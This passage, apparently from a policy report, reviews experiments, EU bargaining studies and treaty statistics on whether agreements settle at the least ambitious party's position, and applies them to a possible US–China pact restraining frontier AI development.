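Governments can also change the order in which states join. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) offers a rational-choice explanation for why many international organizations start with few members and expand. If states differ in how much cooperation they want, those that want the most can set the terms first and admit others later. This can produce deeper cooperation than if all of them had negotiated together from the start.

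The earlier example of fixed waits illustrates this. Suppose one state prefers a 12-month wait, another 6 and a third 4, with no agreement in force. If all three negotiate together, the third can hold out for 4 months. If the other two begin alone and settle on 6, the third must later choose between 6 and nothing, and it prefers 6. Once inside, it would like to cut the wait to 4, but the founders can veto that. A fourth state that prefers 2 months would stay out, because it would accept no more than 4. The founders could leave it out until its preferences changed.

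Late entry works here because the founders present the newcomer with a finished agreement. It does not push any state past what it will accept. It also means that the agreement includes fewer states, at least at first. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) finds a related trade-off in a formal model, in which a large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute heavily, and a smaller leading state forms a broader coalition whose members contribute little.

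A pact between only the United States and China cannot start with a smaller group. One of them could begin with its allies and invite the other later, but it would have to restrain its own developers while its main rival remained unrestrained. In the race version of the worked example, A would not do this, and adding allies would not remove its fear of falling behind B. If A and its allies did restrain themselves, B could benefit without joining, just as it preferred A's unconditional restraint when its *b* was below 2. To bring B in, the founders would need to offer members something they could withhold from outsiders.

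## Laboratory tests of agreements set by the lowest proposal

In theory, a matching condition can make a laggard want more restraint. Economists have tested this with students who play simple games for money. Most of these experiments use the smallest-common-denominator rule, under which the lowest proposed minimum binds everyone. This rule builds Underdal's law into the game, so the experiments test how low the lowest proposal will be.

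In each game, players have tokens worth money and decide how many to put into a project that benefits the whole group. In most versions, a player who gives a token gets back less than it is worth, but the group as a whole gains. Selfish players would therefore give little or nothing, although everyone would earn more if all gave. Without further rules, the students who play usually give something at first and less in later rounds.

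### Ten identical players

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, placed 500 students in groups of ten for ten rounds. In each round a player earned

10 × (the group's total contribution) − (own contribution)².

The payoffs in the worked example on AI delays have the same form. A selfish player acting alone gives 5 tokens. If the other nine must match every token, that player wants to give 50, which is also best for the group. In theory, the lowest-proposal rule therefore raises contributions tenfold.

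In practice, contributions under the lowest-proposal rule were only about three times as high as when players could give what they liked, averaging 27.5 tokens compared with 8.9 in the last five rounds. Groups under the rule earned 58 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, while the other groups earned 12 percent.

All ten players had the same payoffs, so none had a material reason to propose less than the others. In *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) report that about 60 percent of the groups under the lowest-proposal rule raised their minimum toward the best level over time, while the other 40 percent kept it low throughout. They suggest that compulsory participation may explain the low minimums, because a player forced into the agreement could hold everyone to a low level with one low proposal.

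Dannenberg and colleagues also let players in some groups choose whether to join the agreement. When members had to contribute the amount that was best for the members as a whole, an average of 3.5 out of ten players joined. Halving the required contribution did not attract more. When the lowest proposal among members set the minimum contribution, an average of 5.1 joined. Larger coalitions chose less ambitious minimums relative to what would have been best for them, and players were less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum. Players were probably attracted to the agreement partly because they could keep it weak.

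Upadhyay (2025) studied coalitions among players who differ in how much they care about the worst-off member of the group. Giving players the chance to form a coalition sorted them by their preferences and raised contributions. This fits the earlier argument for starting with the keen states.

### Players who benefit unequally

*The impact of burden sharing rules on the voluntary provision* (Kesternich, Lange and Sturm, 2014) reports an experiment with 336 students in groups of four, where some players had more to gain than others. Each player had 20 tokens per round. Every token put into the shared project returned 0.3 to each of two low-benefit players and 0.7 to each of two high-benefit players. If an equal minimum contribution rises by one token, all four players give one more, so a low-benefit player gives 1 and gets back 1.2. Even low-benefit players should therefore propose the full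 20.

In the last five of the ten rounds, players gave an average of 3.9 tokens without a minimum and 6.4 with the same minimum for everyone. In a second version, players proposed a total for the group instead of an amount per person, and gave an average of 6.8.

Players proposed about 11 tokens per person on average, but the lowest proposal in each group averaged 4.9. The two types made almost the same proposals, 11.1 and 11.4 on average, so the lowest proposal did not reliably come from a low-benefit player. Kesternich and colleagues suggest that low-benefit players might propose less than the maximum because they dislike the high-benefit players' higher earnings or expect those players to give extra voluntarily.

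Another rule divided the burden to equalize earnings. Each high-benefit player had to cover 45 percent of the group's minimum and each low-benefit player 5 percent, until the high-benefit players had given everything. Average contributions rose to 9.9 tokens. Low-benefit players earned 28.5 per round instead of 21.9 under the equal minimum, and high-benefit players earned about as much as before. An unequal burden can therefore lead cautious players to accept a higher total, and some real treaties use the same idea.

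The rule closest to a two-party pact had each type of player set a minimum only for itself. The two high-benefit players had identical interests under this rule, and each would get back 1.4 for every token that both gave. They gave 9.9 tokens each, up from 5.8 without a minimum but only half the amount that would have best served their self-interest.

### Voting on how to share the burden

Players in these experiments did not choose the rule, but some of the 363 students in *Voting for burden sharing rules in public goods games* (Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm, 2017) did. Each group had three players, with 20, 30 and 40 tokens, and every token contributed to the project earned each player 0.6. Sixty groups voted on whether to require equal contributions, contributions in proportion to wealth, or contributions that equalized earnings. The lowest proposal then set the minimum contributions under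 the chosen rule. Groups that had not agreed on a rule after three votes played without a minimum.

Under majority voting, 97 percent of groups agreed, compared with 58 percent under unanimity. This gap is limited evidence about bargaining, because random votes would have produced agreement 99 percent of the time under majority voting and 30 percent under unanimity. Groups that needed unanimity agreed about twice as often as they would have by chance.

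The richest players often made the concession. Under unanimity, 61 percent of them voted in the first round for equal contributions, the rule that should have earned them the most, but only 24 percent did so in the third. Most switched to proportional contributions. They did not shift this way under majority voting. Gallier and colleagues suggest that the richest players realized their vote was pivotal and wanted to avoid having no rule. A veto can thus make its holder more willing to compromise if the outcome without an agreement is bad enough.

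Groups that failed to agree gave an average of 8.1 tokens, against 17.5 in groups that never voted and played without a minimum from the start. Gallier and colleagues speculate that failure left players disappointed and uncooperative, but they cannot rule out that uncooperative players caused the failures. If disappointment did reduce giving, failed talks between two governments would leave them with a worse fallback than they had before.

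Even with these failures, groups that voted earned more in the last five rounds than groups with no minimum and no vote. In *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014) also found that a binding unanimous vote raised contributions above the voluntary level. In their game, total contributions had to reach a threshold, but the players did not know how high it was.

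### Individual, complex and uniform commitments

Schmidt and Ockenfels compared the lowest-proposal rule with other ways of negotiating. Their 500 students in Munich played in groups of four, with new partners in each of five rounds. In the main version, the players differed in wealth and in what they gained from the project. For each token anyone contributed, two players received 0.4, one received 0.6, and one received 0.8. Players first decided whether to join the talks, and those who did had three minutes to exchange proposals on a screen.

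- **Individual commitments.** Each player chose only their own contribution, much as governments do under the Paris Agreement on climate change.
- **A complex common commitment.** The participants had to agree unanimously on a list with a separate figure for each of them.
- **A uniform common commitment.** Each participant proposed one minimum for all, and the lowest proposal became binding.

The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the level that would have been best for the group.

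| Version of the game | Individual | Complex | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal players, enforced commitments | 45 | 48 | 83 |
| Unequal players, no enforcement | 34 | 34 | 52 |
| Identical players, enforced commitments | 41 | 58 | 57 |

Individual commitments did poorly because a player who promised more got nothing in return. The complex commitment let players trade promises, and groups that agreed on a list committed to 87 percent of the best level. But only 43 percent of the talks produced an agreement, since each player preferred a list that required more from the others. Under the uniform rule, talks could not fail because there was always a lowest proposal. Participants committed to an average of 89 percent of the best level, and to 96 percent when all four took part.

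The uniform rule's advantage over the complex rule therefore came mostly from avoiding deadlock. When the players were identical, the complex rule did just as well, because an equal split was the obvious answer. Washington and Beijing could not rely on this advantage, because neither has to accept a procedure that always ends in an agreement.

The payoffs also favored the uniform rule. The group did best with a total of 300 tokens. The two players who benefited most from each token gained nothing from a total above 300, while the other two would have preferred 340. The players with the lowest ideal total therefore wanted what was best for the group, so letting them set the level did the group no harm. Similarly, in the other laboratory games here, hardly any player acting selfishly should have wanted a common minimum far below the group's best. In the worked example on AI delays, by contrast,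 the laggard might want a delay of one month when 3.5 months would be best for the two sides together.

Schmidt and Ockenfels do not expect the rule to work among all the world's countries, since some will always be unwilling to do much. They suggest starting with a club of major economies such as the United States, Europe, China and Japan.

### Reluctant delegations at a model UN

The Model United Nations experiment did include real laggards. Hofmann and colleagues ran six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland, at which 120 students represented ten delegations, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. At each conference, one committee negotiated a non-binding global goal and then let each country choose its own binding cut in emissions. The other committee negotiated a single carbon price that would bind every country voting for it. A resolution needed five of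 the ten votes.

Average emissions from 2030 to 2050 were about 20 percent below their 2010 level with the common price and about 5 percent below it with individual cuts, but the difference was statistically significant only for 2050. The common-price resolution won the votes of 93 percent of delegations, compared with 80 percent for the individual-cuts resolution. These votes affected the emissions totals because Hofmann and colleagues assumed that any country voting against a resolution would increase its emissions by 40 percent. The US delegation voted against the individual-cuts resolution at five of the six conferences.

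The common price brought the delegations' cuts closer together. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States did more under it than with individual cuts, while the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia did less. Strict matching can also lead more ambitious parties to do less, but here the gains from the reluctant delegations outweighed the losses. The results may also overstate the losses, because they did not count the higher domestic prices that the EU and Japan sometimes offered to set.

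No country had a veto, but the reluctant delegations still lowered the price. Russia and Saudi Arabia, and less often the United States, offered their votes in exchange for a lower price, and the other delegations often accepted. Hofmann and colleagues think the other countries would probably have adopted much higher prices if these countries had stayed out. The majority could have gone ahead without them but preferred a broader, weaker agreement.

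### Side deals among unequal players

*A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) tested whether some players could help their group by agreeing among themselves first. In most of the groups, two rich players had £30 each and four poor players had £10 each. Each player demanded to keep some share of that money, and the group succeeded if the demands added up to no more than 60 percent of the £100 total. As long as the group kept failing, the limit fell by ten percentage points every two rounds. A group that failed in all eight rounds kept a tenth of its money.

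In some groups the rich players, the poor players or both could first make a side deal that set a binding cap on their own demands. The cap was the average of the members' proposals, so this did not test the lowest-proposal rule. Without side deals, 64 percent of the unequal groups succeeded in the first two rounds, compared with 80 percent when the poor could make them, 50 percent when the rich could and 55 percent when both could. Gosnell and Tavoni found no conclusive evidence that side deals helped.

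In the experiments, one side's restraint could weaken the other's. For each additional rich player who had met the target in one round, poor players raised their demands in the next by almost four percentage points. Rich players responded similarly to restraint by poor players. This supports Underdal's warning that others may do less once someone has made a sacrifice. A US–China deal meant to set an example for a wider AI agreement could likewise lead other countries to do less.

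### Promises that nobody enforces

In the main version of Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, the computer enforced players' commitments. Without enforcement, players under the uniform rule promised 78 percent of the best level and delivered 52 percent, while players making individual commitments promised 65 percent and delivered 34 percent. The uniform rule still did best, but enforcement affected its results more than those of the others.

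A later experiment by Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect in the voluntary provision*, was less encouraging. It tested a rule modeled on the Paris Agreement, under which players may raise their contributions from one period to the next but never lower them. The data came from 464 participants in groups of four identical players. A selfish player would give 15 tokens out of 100, and the best level for the group was 90. Alt and colleagues scored cooperation from 0 percent at 15 tokens to 100 percent at 90.

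Groups that could contribute freely scored about 38 percent. The ban on lowering contributions reduced the score to 24.5 percent, because players started low to avoid being held to high contributions that others did not match. Adding a binding minimum, set by the lowest proposal, raised the score to 49.3 percent. With a non-binding minimum instead, the score was about 34 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the ban alone.

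Each group played five separate games with the same members. In the first game, groups with a non-binding minimum did at least as well as those with a binding one. Then some players in the non-binding groups gave less than the agreed minimum, and others responded by giving less themselves. By the fifth game, the average contribution in these groups was below the minimum the players had just chosen.

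This may explain why Schmidt and Ockenfels got a better result without enforcement. Their players changed partners every round, so nobody could watch the same partners repeatedly break their promises. Washington and Beijing would face each other repeatedly, as the players did in Alt and colleagues' study. Repetition can also build trust if the parties can adjust their commitments. In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (2024), Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm combined laboratory experiments with simulations and found that players cooperated more when they could revise their commitments more often. Two governments might therefore do better with short commitments that they renew often than with a long one that they can only tighten.

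A compulsory minimum may also lead otherwise generous players to give less. Schmidt and Ockenfels cite evidence of this effect, although other experiments found little or none. Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025) address the same concern in *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*.

### From small groups to two rivals

The experiments are good evidence that a lowest-proposal rule can beat voluntary action when someone enforces the result. They are much weaker evidence about a pledge between two rival powers, partly because the groups had three to ten members. Matching is a weaker incentive in a pair, because each token a player gives brings in only one other. The table shows what a player would get back for giving up 1 more token if every other member did the same.

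| Player | Return with the whole group | Return with only two members |
|---|---|---|
| Low-benefit player in Kesternich and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Players with the lowest benefit in Schmidt and Ockenfels | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Any player in Gallier and colleagues | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| High-benefit player in Kesternich and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.4 |

A return below 1 means that a selfish player would propose nothing. In two of the three experiments, the players with the least to gain would therefore have refused any equal minimum in a two-player pact. This calculation assumes that each token is worth as much to a player in a pair as in the full group. If the United States and China received most of the benefit of each other's restraint on AI, matching that restraint could still be worthwhile for both.

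The players were also mostly students who typically earned between €10 and €20, and each decided alone. A government has to answer to a legislature, companies and armed forces, and it may have far more to lose. The Model UN conferences were more realistic in some ways, but their delegates did not face the consequences of what they agreed.

The most important difference is that a player in the laboratory games who gave less than the others saved some tokens but gained no lasting advantage over them. A race, as in the second version of the worked example, makes a matched pledge more useful but also more tempting to break. Players in Alt and colleagues' experiment abandoned a non-binding minimum when breaking it could gain them only a few euros. A government that expected a lasting military or commercial lead would have a much stronger reason to break its word.

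## Statistical studies of whether treaties settle at the laggard's position

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets every player's payoffs. A researcher who studies a real treaty has to estimate what each government wants.

Suppose three countries are negotiating an equal percentage cut in a pollutant, and they prefer cuts of 50, 30 and 10 percent. To test Underdal's law, a researcher should measure these positions before the talks, because governments may later claim they had always wanted the result. The researcher must then measure the outcome on the same scale. A cut of 10 percent would fit the law, while a cut of 30 percent, the average of the three positions, would probably count against it.

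A cut of 15 percent would be harder to interpret, because the floor can be higher than the laggard's preferred level. The researcher therefore has to find out both what the third country prefers and what it would accept.

The researcher must also estimate what each country would have done without a treaty. If the third country already planned to cut by 10 percent, a treaty at that level would not require it to do anything more. Few studies have come close to measuring all of this. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) write in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that they know of no large statistical study that models both how states negotiate treaties and how they ratify them.

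### How often decisions need general consent

The law's premise that decisions need the consent of all the parties is easier to check. For the University of Giessen's *International Regimes Database*, 46 experts coded 23 international environmental regimes, the sets of treaties and rules that govern particular problems. The table gives the percentages that Hovi and Sprinz took from it. Unanimity usually means that every member votes in favor, and consensus usually means that no member objects.

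| Decision rule | Formal rule (%) | Rule in practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 27 | 21 |
| Consensus | 20 | 58 |
| Qualified majority | 22 | 8 |
| Simple majority | 3 | 1 |
| Other voting | 3 | 0 |
| Right to opt out or object | 10 | 7 |
| No decision rule | 14 | 3 |

The combined share of unanimity and consensus rises from 47 to 79 percent, and the whole increase comes from consensus. The combined share still rises from 55 to 82 percent without the "no decision rule" entries, so members seeking consensus because their treaty has no decision rule could explain only part of the increase.

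Governments avoid outvoting a reluctant member, probably in part because a majority can adopt a rule but cannot carry it out in a state that opposes it. This supports Underdal's view that the significant parties hold a veto in practice, whatever the treaty provides.

However, consensus does not always give the laggard a veto. A state that knows the others can outvote it may give way without a vote, accepting more than it would if it could block the decision. The database does not separate these cases from those in which the majority gave way. The 79 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often the law's premise holds.

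The percentages are shares of expert codings, not of treaties or decisions. There were 1,634 codings of formal rules and 1,291 of rules in practice, and the experts could record several rules for the same part of a regime. Environmental regimes are not unusual in relying on consensus. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organizations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making.

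### Bargaining in the European Union

Some of the most direct tests of whether agreements settle at the laggard's position come from the European Union, because its members negotiate constantly and specialists can say where each of them stands. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Thomson, Stokman and colleagues asked experts to estimate the positions of the governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament on 162 disputed issues. They placed these positions and the final decisions on scales from 0 to 100 and compared the predictions of rival models.

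The most accurate models predicted a compromise close to an average of the parties' positions, weighted by each party's power and how much it cared about the issue. Models based on the formal voting procedures were less accurate. If the laggard had usually set the result, an average would have predicted it poorly.

Many of these decisions required only a qualified majority, so they test the law less directly than the number of issues suggests. The members also had to keep working together afterward, and often cared more about reaching a decision than about getting the one they preferred. A veto is less useful to a government that would suffer from using it. The richest players in Gallier and colleagues' voting experiment made concessions, apparently for the same reason.

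Changes to the EU's treaties fit the law better because they need every government's consent. In *Bargaining Power at Europe's Intergovernmental Conferences* (2008), Slapin studied the 1996–97 conference, where Britain failed to curb the Court of Justice. Theories based on veto power explained the results better than theories in which large states dominate. This is evidence from a single conference that a veto matters more than size, but it doesn't show that the laggard always wins.

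Hovi and Sprinz describe a negotiation whose decision rule changed partway through. In the late 1980s, European governments were negotiating a requirement for catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. Under unanimity, a large group of reluctant countries held up the rules for small cars. After the European Community moved to majority voting, its members could agree on an ambitious standard. The comparison is useful because the members and the issue stayed the same, but Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors also contributed.

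The EU results give some reason to expect a stricter agreement than the laggard prefers, even when both parties have vetoes. If one government wanted a 12-month wait before releasing a frontier AI system and the other wanted 2 months, an even compromise would be 7 months, but the laggard in the earlier example would accept no more than 4. The United States and China, however, have no common legislature, court or budget, and either would lose much less by walking away from talks than an EU member would. Their bargaining would probably be more like negotiations over a first treaty than ordinary European lawmaking.

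### Why high compliance may be a bad sign

States seem to keep most of their treaty commitments, and some scholars have concluded from this that treaties seldom need strong enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom disputed that conclusion in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that governments may comply because their treaties require little more than they would have done anyway.

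They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs hardly any enforcement, because no member gains much by cheating. Deeper agreements usually make cheating more tempting, so members need stronger penalties to deter it. Researchers who study only the compliance rate may therefore mistake a shallow treaty for a successful one.

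The North Sea herring fleets easily stayed within their 1975 limit while the stock collapsed. The United States and China could comply just as perfectly with a cap on training runs if it were set at a size neither planned to reach.

Downs and colleagues also cite the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on pollution. In a passage that Bernauer and colleagues quote, they write that governments reached consensus by "eliminating any meaningful restrictions on dumping" and omitting any means of enforcing the minimal targets that remained. They call the plan an embarrassing failure because pollution increased and dolphin hunting continued.

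The law predicts this, but Downs and colleagues' own definition reveals a weakness in the example. Rising pollution does not prove that the plan had no effect, because pollution might have risen even faster without it. Their argument shows that high compliance is compatible with shallow treaties. To find out how many treaties are shallow, researchers need to estimate what states would have done without them.

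### What European states would have done about sulphur anyway

Researchers have made several such estimates for sulphur dioxide, a pollutant that drifts across borders and acidifies lakes and forests. Under the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, each member promised to cut its emissions by at least 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. The 1994 Oslo Protocol replaced this uniform minimum cut with a different emissions ceiling for each country.

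*The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction* (Finus and Tjøtta, 2003) compared the Oslo targets with the Nash equilibrium, in which each country makes the cuts that are best for itself given what the others do, and with the social optimum, the cuts that would be best for all the countries together. According to *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018), the targets were very close to the Nash equilibrium, so the treaty required little more than self-interest would have produced.

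Finus and Tjøtta also concluded that, although the protocol was shallow, more ambitious targets would have been impossible because countries had such strong incentives to leave the work to others. This is the sulphur result closest to Underdal's claim. But it depends on calculated costs and benefits for each country, and a government that valued its forests more highly than Finus and Tjøtta assumed in their model would have cut emissions more on its own.

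Other researchers have compared the emissions of countries that ratified with those of countries that did not. The main difficulty is that governments choose whether to ratify. A country that is already closing its coal plants can promise a 30 percent cut at little extra cost, so its emissions may fall after it ratifies even if the treaty has no effect. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to correct for this self-selection in data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. They found that ratifying countries had cut their emissions significantly, but that the Helsinki Protocol itself had no discernible effect.

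Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, reached the opposite conclusion using data on 30 countries from 1960 to 2002. They compared changes in emissions growth in ratifying and non-ratifying countries, and estimated that the Helsinki Protocol reduced emissions by about 3 percent a year and the Oslo Protocol by about 4 percent. To judge whether such effects could arise by chance, they randomly assigned 1,000 sets of placebo protocols to countries and estimated their effects too.

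In the version published in a journal, however, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) allowed each country's emissions to follow its own curved trend over time and found no significant effect of either protocol. Both versions covered the same countries and years, so the result depends heavily on the method.

Isaksen argues that the later method hid the effect. If a country's emissions start to fall because of a treaty, a flexible trend fitted to the whole period will bend downward with them, leaving little for the treaty to explain. Isaksen instead built a "synthetic control" for each ratifying country, a weighted mix of non-ratifying countries whose earlier emissions had followed nearly the same path. The estimated effect in year *t* is

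*Y*ₜ − Σ *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼₜ,

where *Y*ₜ is the ratifying country's emissions, *Y*ⱼₜ is the emissions of comparison country *j*, and the weights *w*ⱼ sum to one. Emissions per person are set at 100 in the year before the treaty is assumed to take effect. If a country's emissions then fell to 70 while those of its synthetic control fell to 90, the estimated effect would be −20 points.

Using this method, Isaksen found that sulphur emissions in the countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol were 23 percent below the control after five years and 22 percent below it after ten. Isaksen left out Germany and the countries most affected by the collapse of the Soviet Union, since their emissions changed for other reasons. The comparison countries came from around the world, which reduced the risk that the protocol had influenced them too.

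The dates make this result less persuasive. Isaksen counted from 1980, but the protocol opened for signature only in July 1985, when the gap was already close to its widest. When Isaksen counted from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

Isaksen's explanation is that governments acted early. They had signed a general convention on air pollution in 1979, and if they expected 1980 to become the baseline, any cuts after that year would count toward their targets. But the emissions data also fit another explanation, which Isaksen acknowledges. Countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to ratify. The protocol would then just reflect what its members were doing anyway, much as Downs and colleagues suspected of treaties in general.

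Two later protocols provide stronger evidence that a treaty can change what states do. The 1988 Sofia Protocol aimed to return emissions of nitrogen oxides to their 1987 level by the end of 1994. The 1991 Geneva Protocol offered a choice of targets for volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog. For each, Isaksen counted from the year before governments met to adopt it, so early action is less of a problem. Emissions under the Sofia Protocol were 11 percent below the synthetic control after five years and 18 percent below it after ten. The figures for the Geneva Protocol were 15 and 20 percent. An earlier study that Isaksen cites also found that the Sofia Protocol had an effect, of about 2.1 percent a year. Isaksen (2020), the journal version of the paper, also found that emissions fell much further than in the synthetic controls under all three protocols.

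The Sofia target only froze emissions, a modest commitment that a laggard might well accept. It could still require restraint, because emissions might otherwise have grown. Similarly, a promise not to exceed the size of today's largest AI training run would sound weak but, if kept, would become demanding within a few years.

None of these studies measured what the least willing member would have accepted, so they cannot show whether a treaty settled at that level. They test whether it went beyond what states would have done alone. Underdal's law allows this because a laggard may accept more when others act too, as in the worked example on AI delays. Britain, Poland, Greece and Ireland were among the most reluctant countries and did not sign the Helsinki Protocol, so its 30 percent target reflected, at most, the limits of the countries that did.

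### Whether demanding treaties attract fewer members

If all members of a treaty have the same obligations, admitting a more reluctant country should weaken those obligations for everyone. Demanding treaties should therefore have fewer members. Scholars call this the trade-off between depth and participation, and they can use it to test the law indirectly, without knowing each government's position.

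Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses a formal model to show that the trade-off depends on all members having to set their policies at the same level. In one example, five states pollute a common body of water. Without a treaty, four would emit 1 unit each and the fifth, which is more reluctant to cut, would emit 2. One of the four proposes a treaty that can set a different limit for each member.

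| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three keen states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Admitting the reluctant state lowers total emissions, and three of the keen states cut more than before because they gain from its cuts. Its reluctance limits its own reduction to a third but does not limit the others' reductions, which reach almost nine-tenths in those three states.

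The model makes cooperation somewhat easier than it is in practice. The reluctant state would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own. It joins because every invited state has to accept before the treaty can take effect, so a refusal would only prolong the talks. Real treaties can usually take effect without some of the states concerned, which makes it easier to stay out.

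Gilligan's examples from history fit the model reasonably well. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) let its members keep different tariffs. It began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the market economies of the time, and its founders did not exclude any country for being too protectionist. The European Community instead adopted a single external tariff, which forced some members to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated in the "Chicken War". The uniform tariff made the more liberal members less liberal, just as strict matching can make a government that is keener to act on AI do less.

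Bernauer and colleagues looked for the trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded each agreement's features and how many countries had ratified it by 2006, and they allowed for how long it had been open and what kind of problem it dealt with. Ratifications ranged from 1 to 180 per agreement.

| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
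| Monitoring | +6% (not significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries only | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

The trade-off is clear only for targets, although Bernauer and colleagues suggest that treaties with their own secretariats may also be more ambitious. Monitoring and enforcement did not seem to deter countries. Countries also did not prefer treaties whose highest body decides by unanimity, which is surprising if governments value a veto as much as Underdal's law implies.

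Assistance appeared to outweigh the effect of targets. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has specific targets, monitoring and enforcement, but also a fund that helps developing countries comply. The statistical model predicted 145 ratifications for it, and it received 164. The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling has targets and monitoring but no assistance. The model predicted 28 ratifications for it, and it received 32. Other predictions were much less accurate. The model predicted 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109.

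These results have two main weaknesses. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a feature was present, so a yearly questionnaire and an intrusive inspection could both count as monitoring. They also concede that most of the monitoring and enforcement provisions may have been little more than nominal, in which case governments had no reason to avoid them.

The other weakness is that the data include only treaties that governments managed to conclude. If negotiators had already weakened the obligations until nearly everyone could accept them, the trade-off would have occurred before ratification and would not show up in these data. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes specific targets seem to deter ratification less than they do.

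They reply that if treaties merely reflected the lowest common denominator, nearly all would attract similar numbers of ratifications, which they do not. That is a fair argument against the most extreme version of the claim. But ratification numbers could vary widely even if the laggards among the main negotiators had set the terms, because a legislature may reject a treaty that its government's negotiators accepted, and many countries that could ratify had little influence on the text.

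*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, notes that the few studies comparing treaties at the time of their creation have found little support for a trade-off between deep commitments and wide membership. Where the trade-off does exist, accepting weaker commitments to gain members may still be worthwhile. Finus (2004) shows in a model that modest targets can attract enough additional countries to reduce total emissions more than ambitious targets would, though still by less than the optimal amount.

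A pledge between only the United States and China offers no such choice. The large effect of assistance also has little bearing on these two countries, since it was strongest among the poorest ones. The monitoring result is more relevant but needs caution, because reporting sulphur emissions reveals little that a government wants to hide, whereas inspectors checking limits on frontier AI might need access to data centers that are also used for commercial and military work.

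## Treaties that decide by majority and let dissenters object

Underdal's law assumes that every significant party must agree. Governments could escape it by letting a majority decide, but few will join a treaty that lets others impose new duties on them. Some treaties therefore combine majority voting with a right to refuse the result. This objection procedure usually has four steps:

1. A majority, often two-thirds or three-fourths of the members voting, adopts a measure.
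2. The treaty's secretariat notifies every member, and a period for objections begins, often of 90 days.
3. A member that stays silent accepts the measure.
4. When the period ends, the measure binds every member except those that objected.

Suppose ten countries fish the same sea and eight vote to close it for a month. One of the two dissenters objects and keeps fishing. The other does not object by the deadline, so the closure binds it too and nine fleets stay in port. If the vote had to be unanimous, all ten could have gone on fishing. With majority voting and a right to object, the least ambitious country limits only its own commitment, provided that the other nine still find the closure worthwhile.

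Counting silence as consent also matters, because governments are slow to accept even measures they support. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, once required about two-thirds of a treaty's members to formally accept each amendment. Between 1966 and 1973, the IMO adopted several amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, but none received enough acceptances, according to *Conventions*, its guide to its treaties. The agency then switched to "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

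### Majorities that bind everyone

Under some treaties, a state that loses the vote has to comply anyway. In Hovi and Sprinz's catalytic converter case, reluctant governments had held up strict emission limits for small cars while decisions required unanimity, but they had to comply once they were outvoted.

After the Community moved to majority voting, the procedure favored those who wanted stricter limits. In 1989 the European Parliament amended the draft to set emission limits that small cars could in practice meet only with a catalytic converter. Once the European Commission endorsed the amendment, the governments could adopt it by a qualified majority but weaken it only by unanimity. If they had done neither, there would have been no new common standard, and carmakers might have faced a different rule in each country. The governments adopted the strict limits, and none could exempt its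 own carmakers.

The reluctant governments had still consented earlier, because every member had to ratify the treaty that introduced majority voting. Under a binding majority rule, a government can therefore veto the adoption of the rule but not the individual measures later passed under it. Britain ratified the treaty partly because it feared exclusion. A government may also accept such a rule because it expects to win most of the votes, or because the rule is part of a larger bargain.

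The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gives its members a narrower power of this kind. Under Article 2, they can "adjust" the schedule for phasing out a chemical that the treaty already controls. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment binds every member after six months, with no right to object. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

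The members have always adopted adjustments by consensus. In 2007, they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, by a decade. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, but the protocol also gave developing countries more time and money to comply, so it is hard to say how much the voting rule contributed. The double majority means that neither developed nor developing countries can impose an adjustment on the other group.

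### The whaling moratorium

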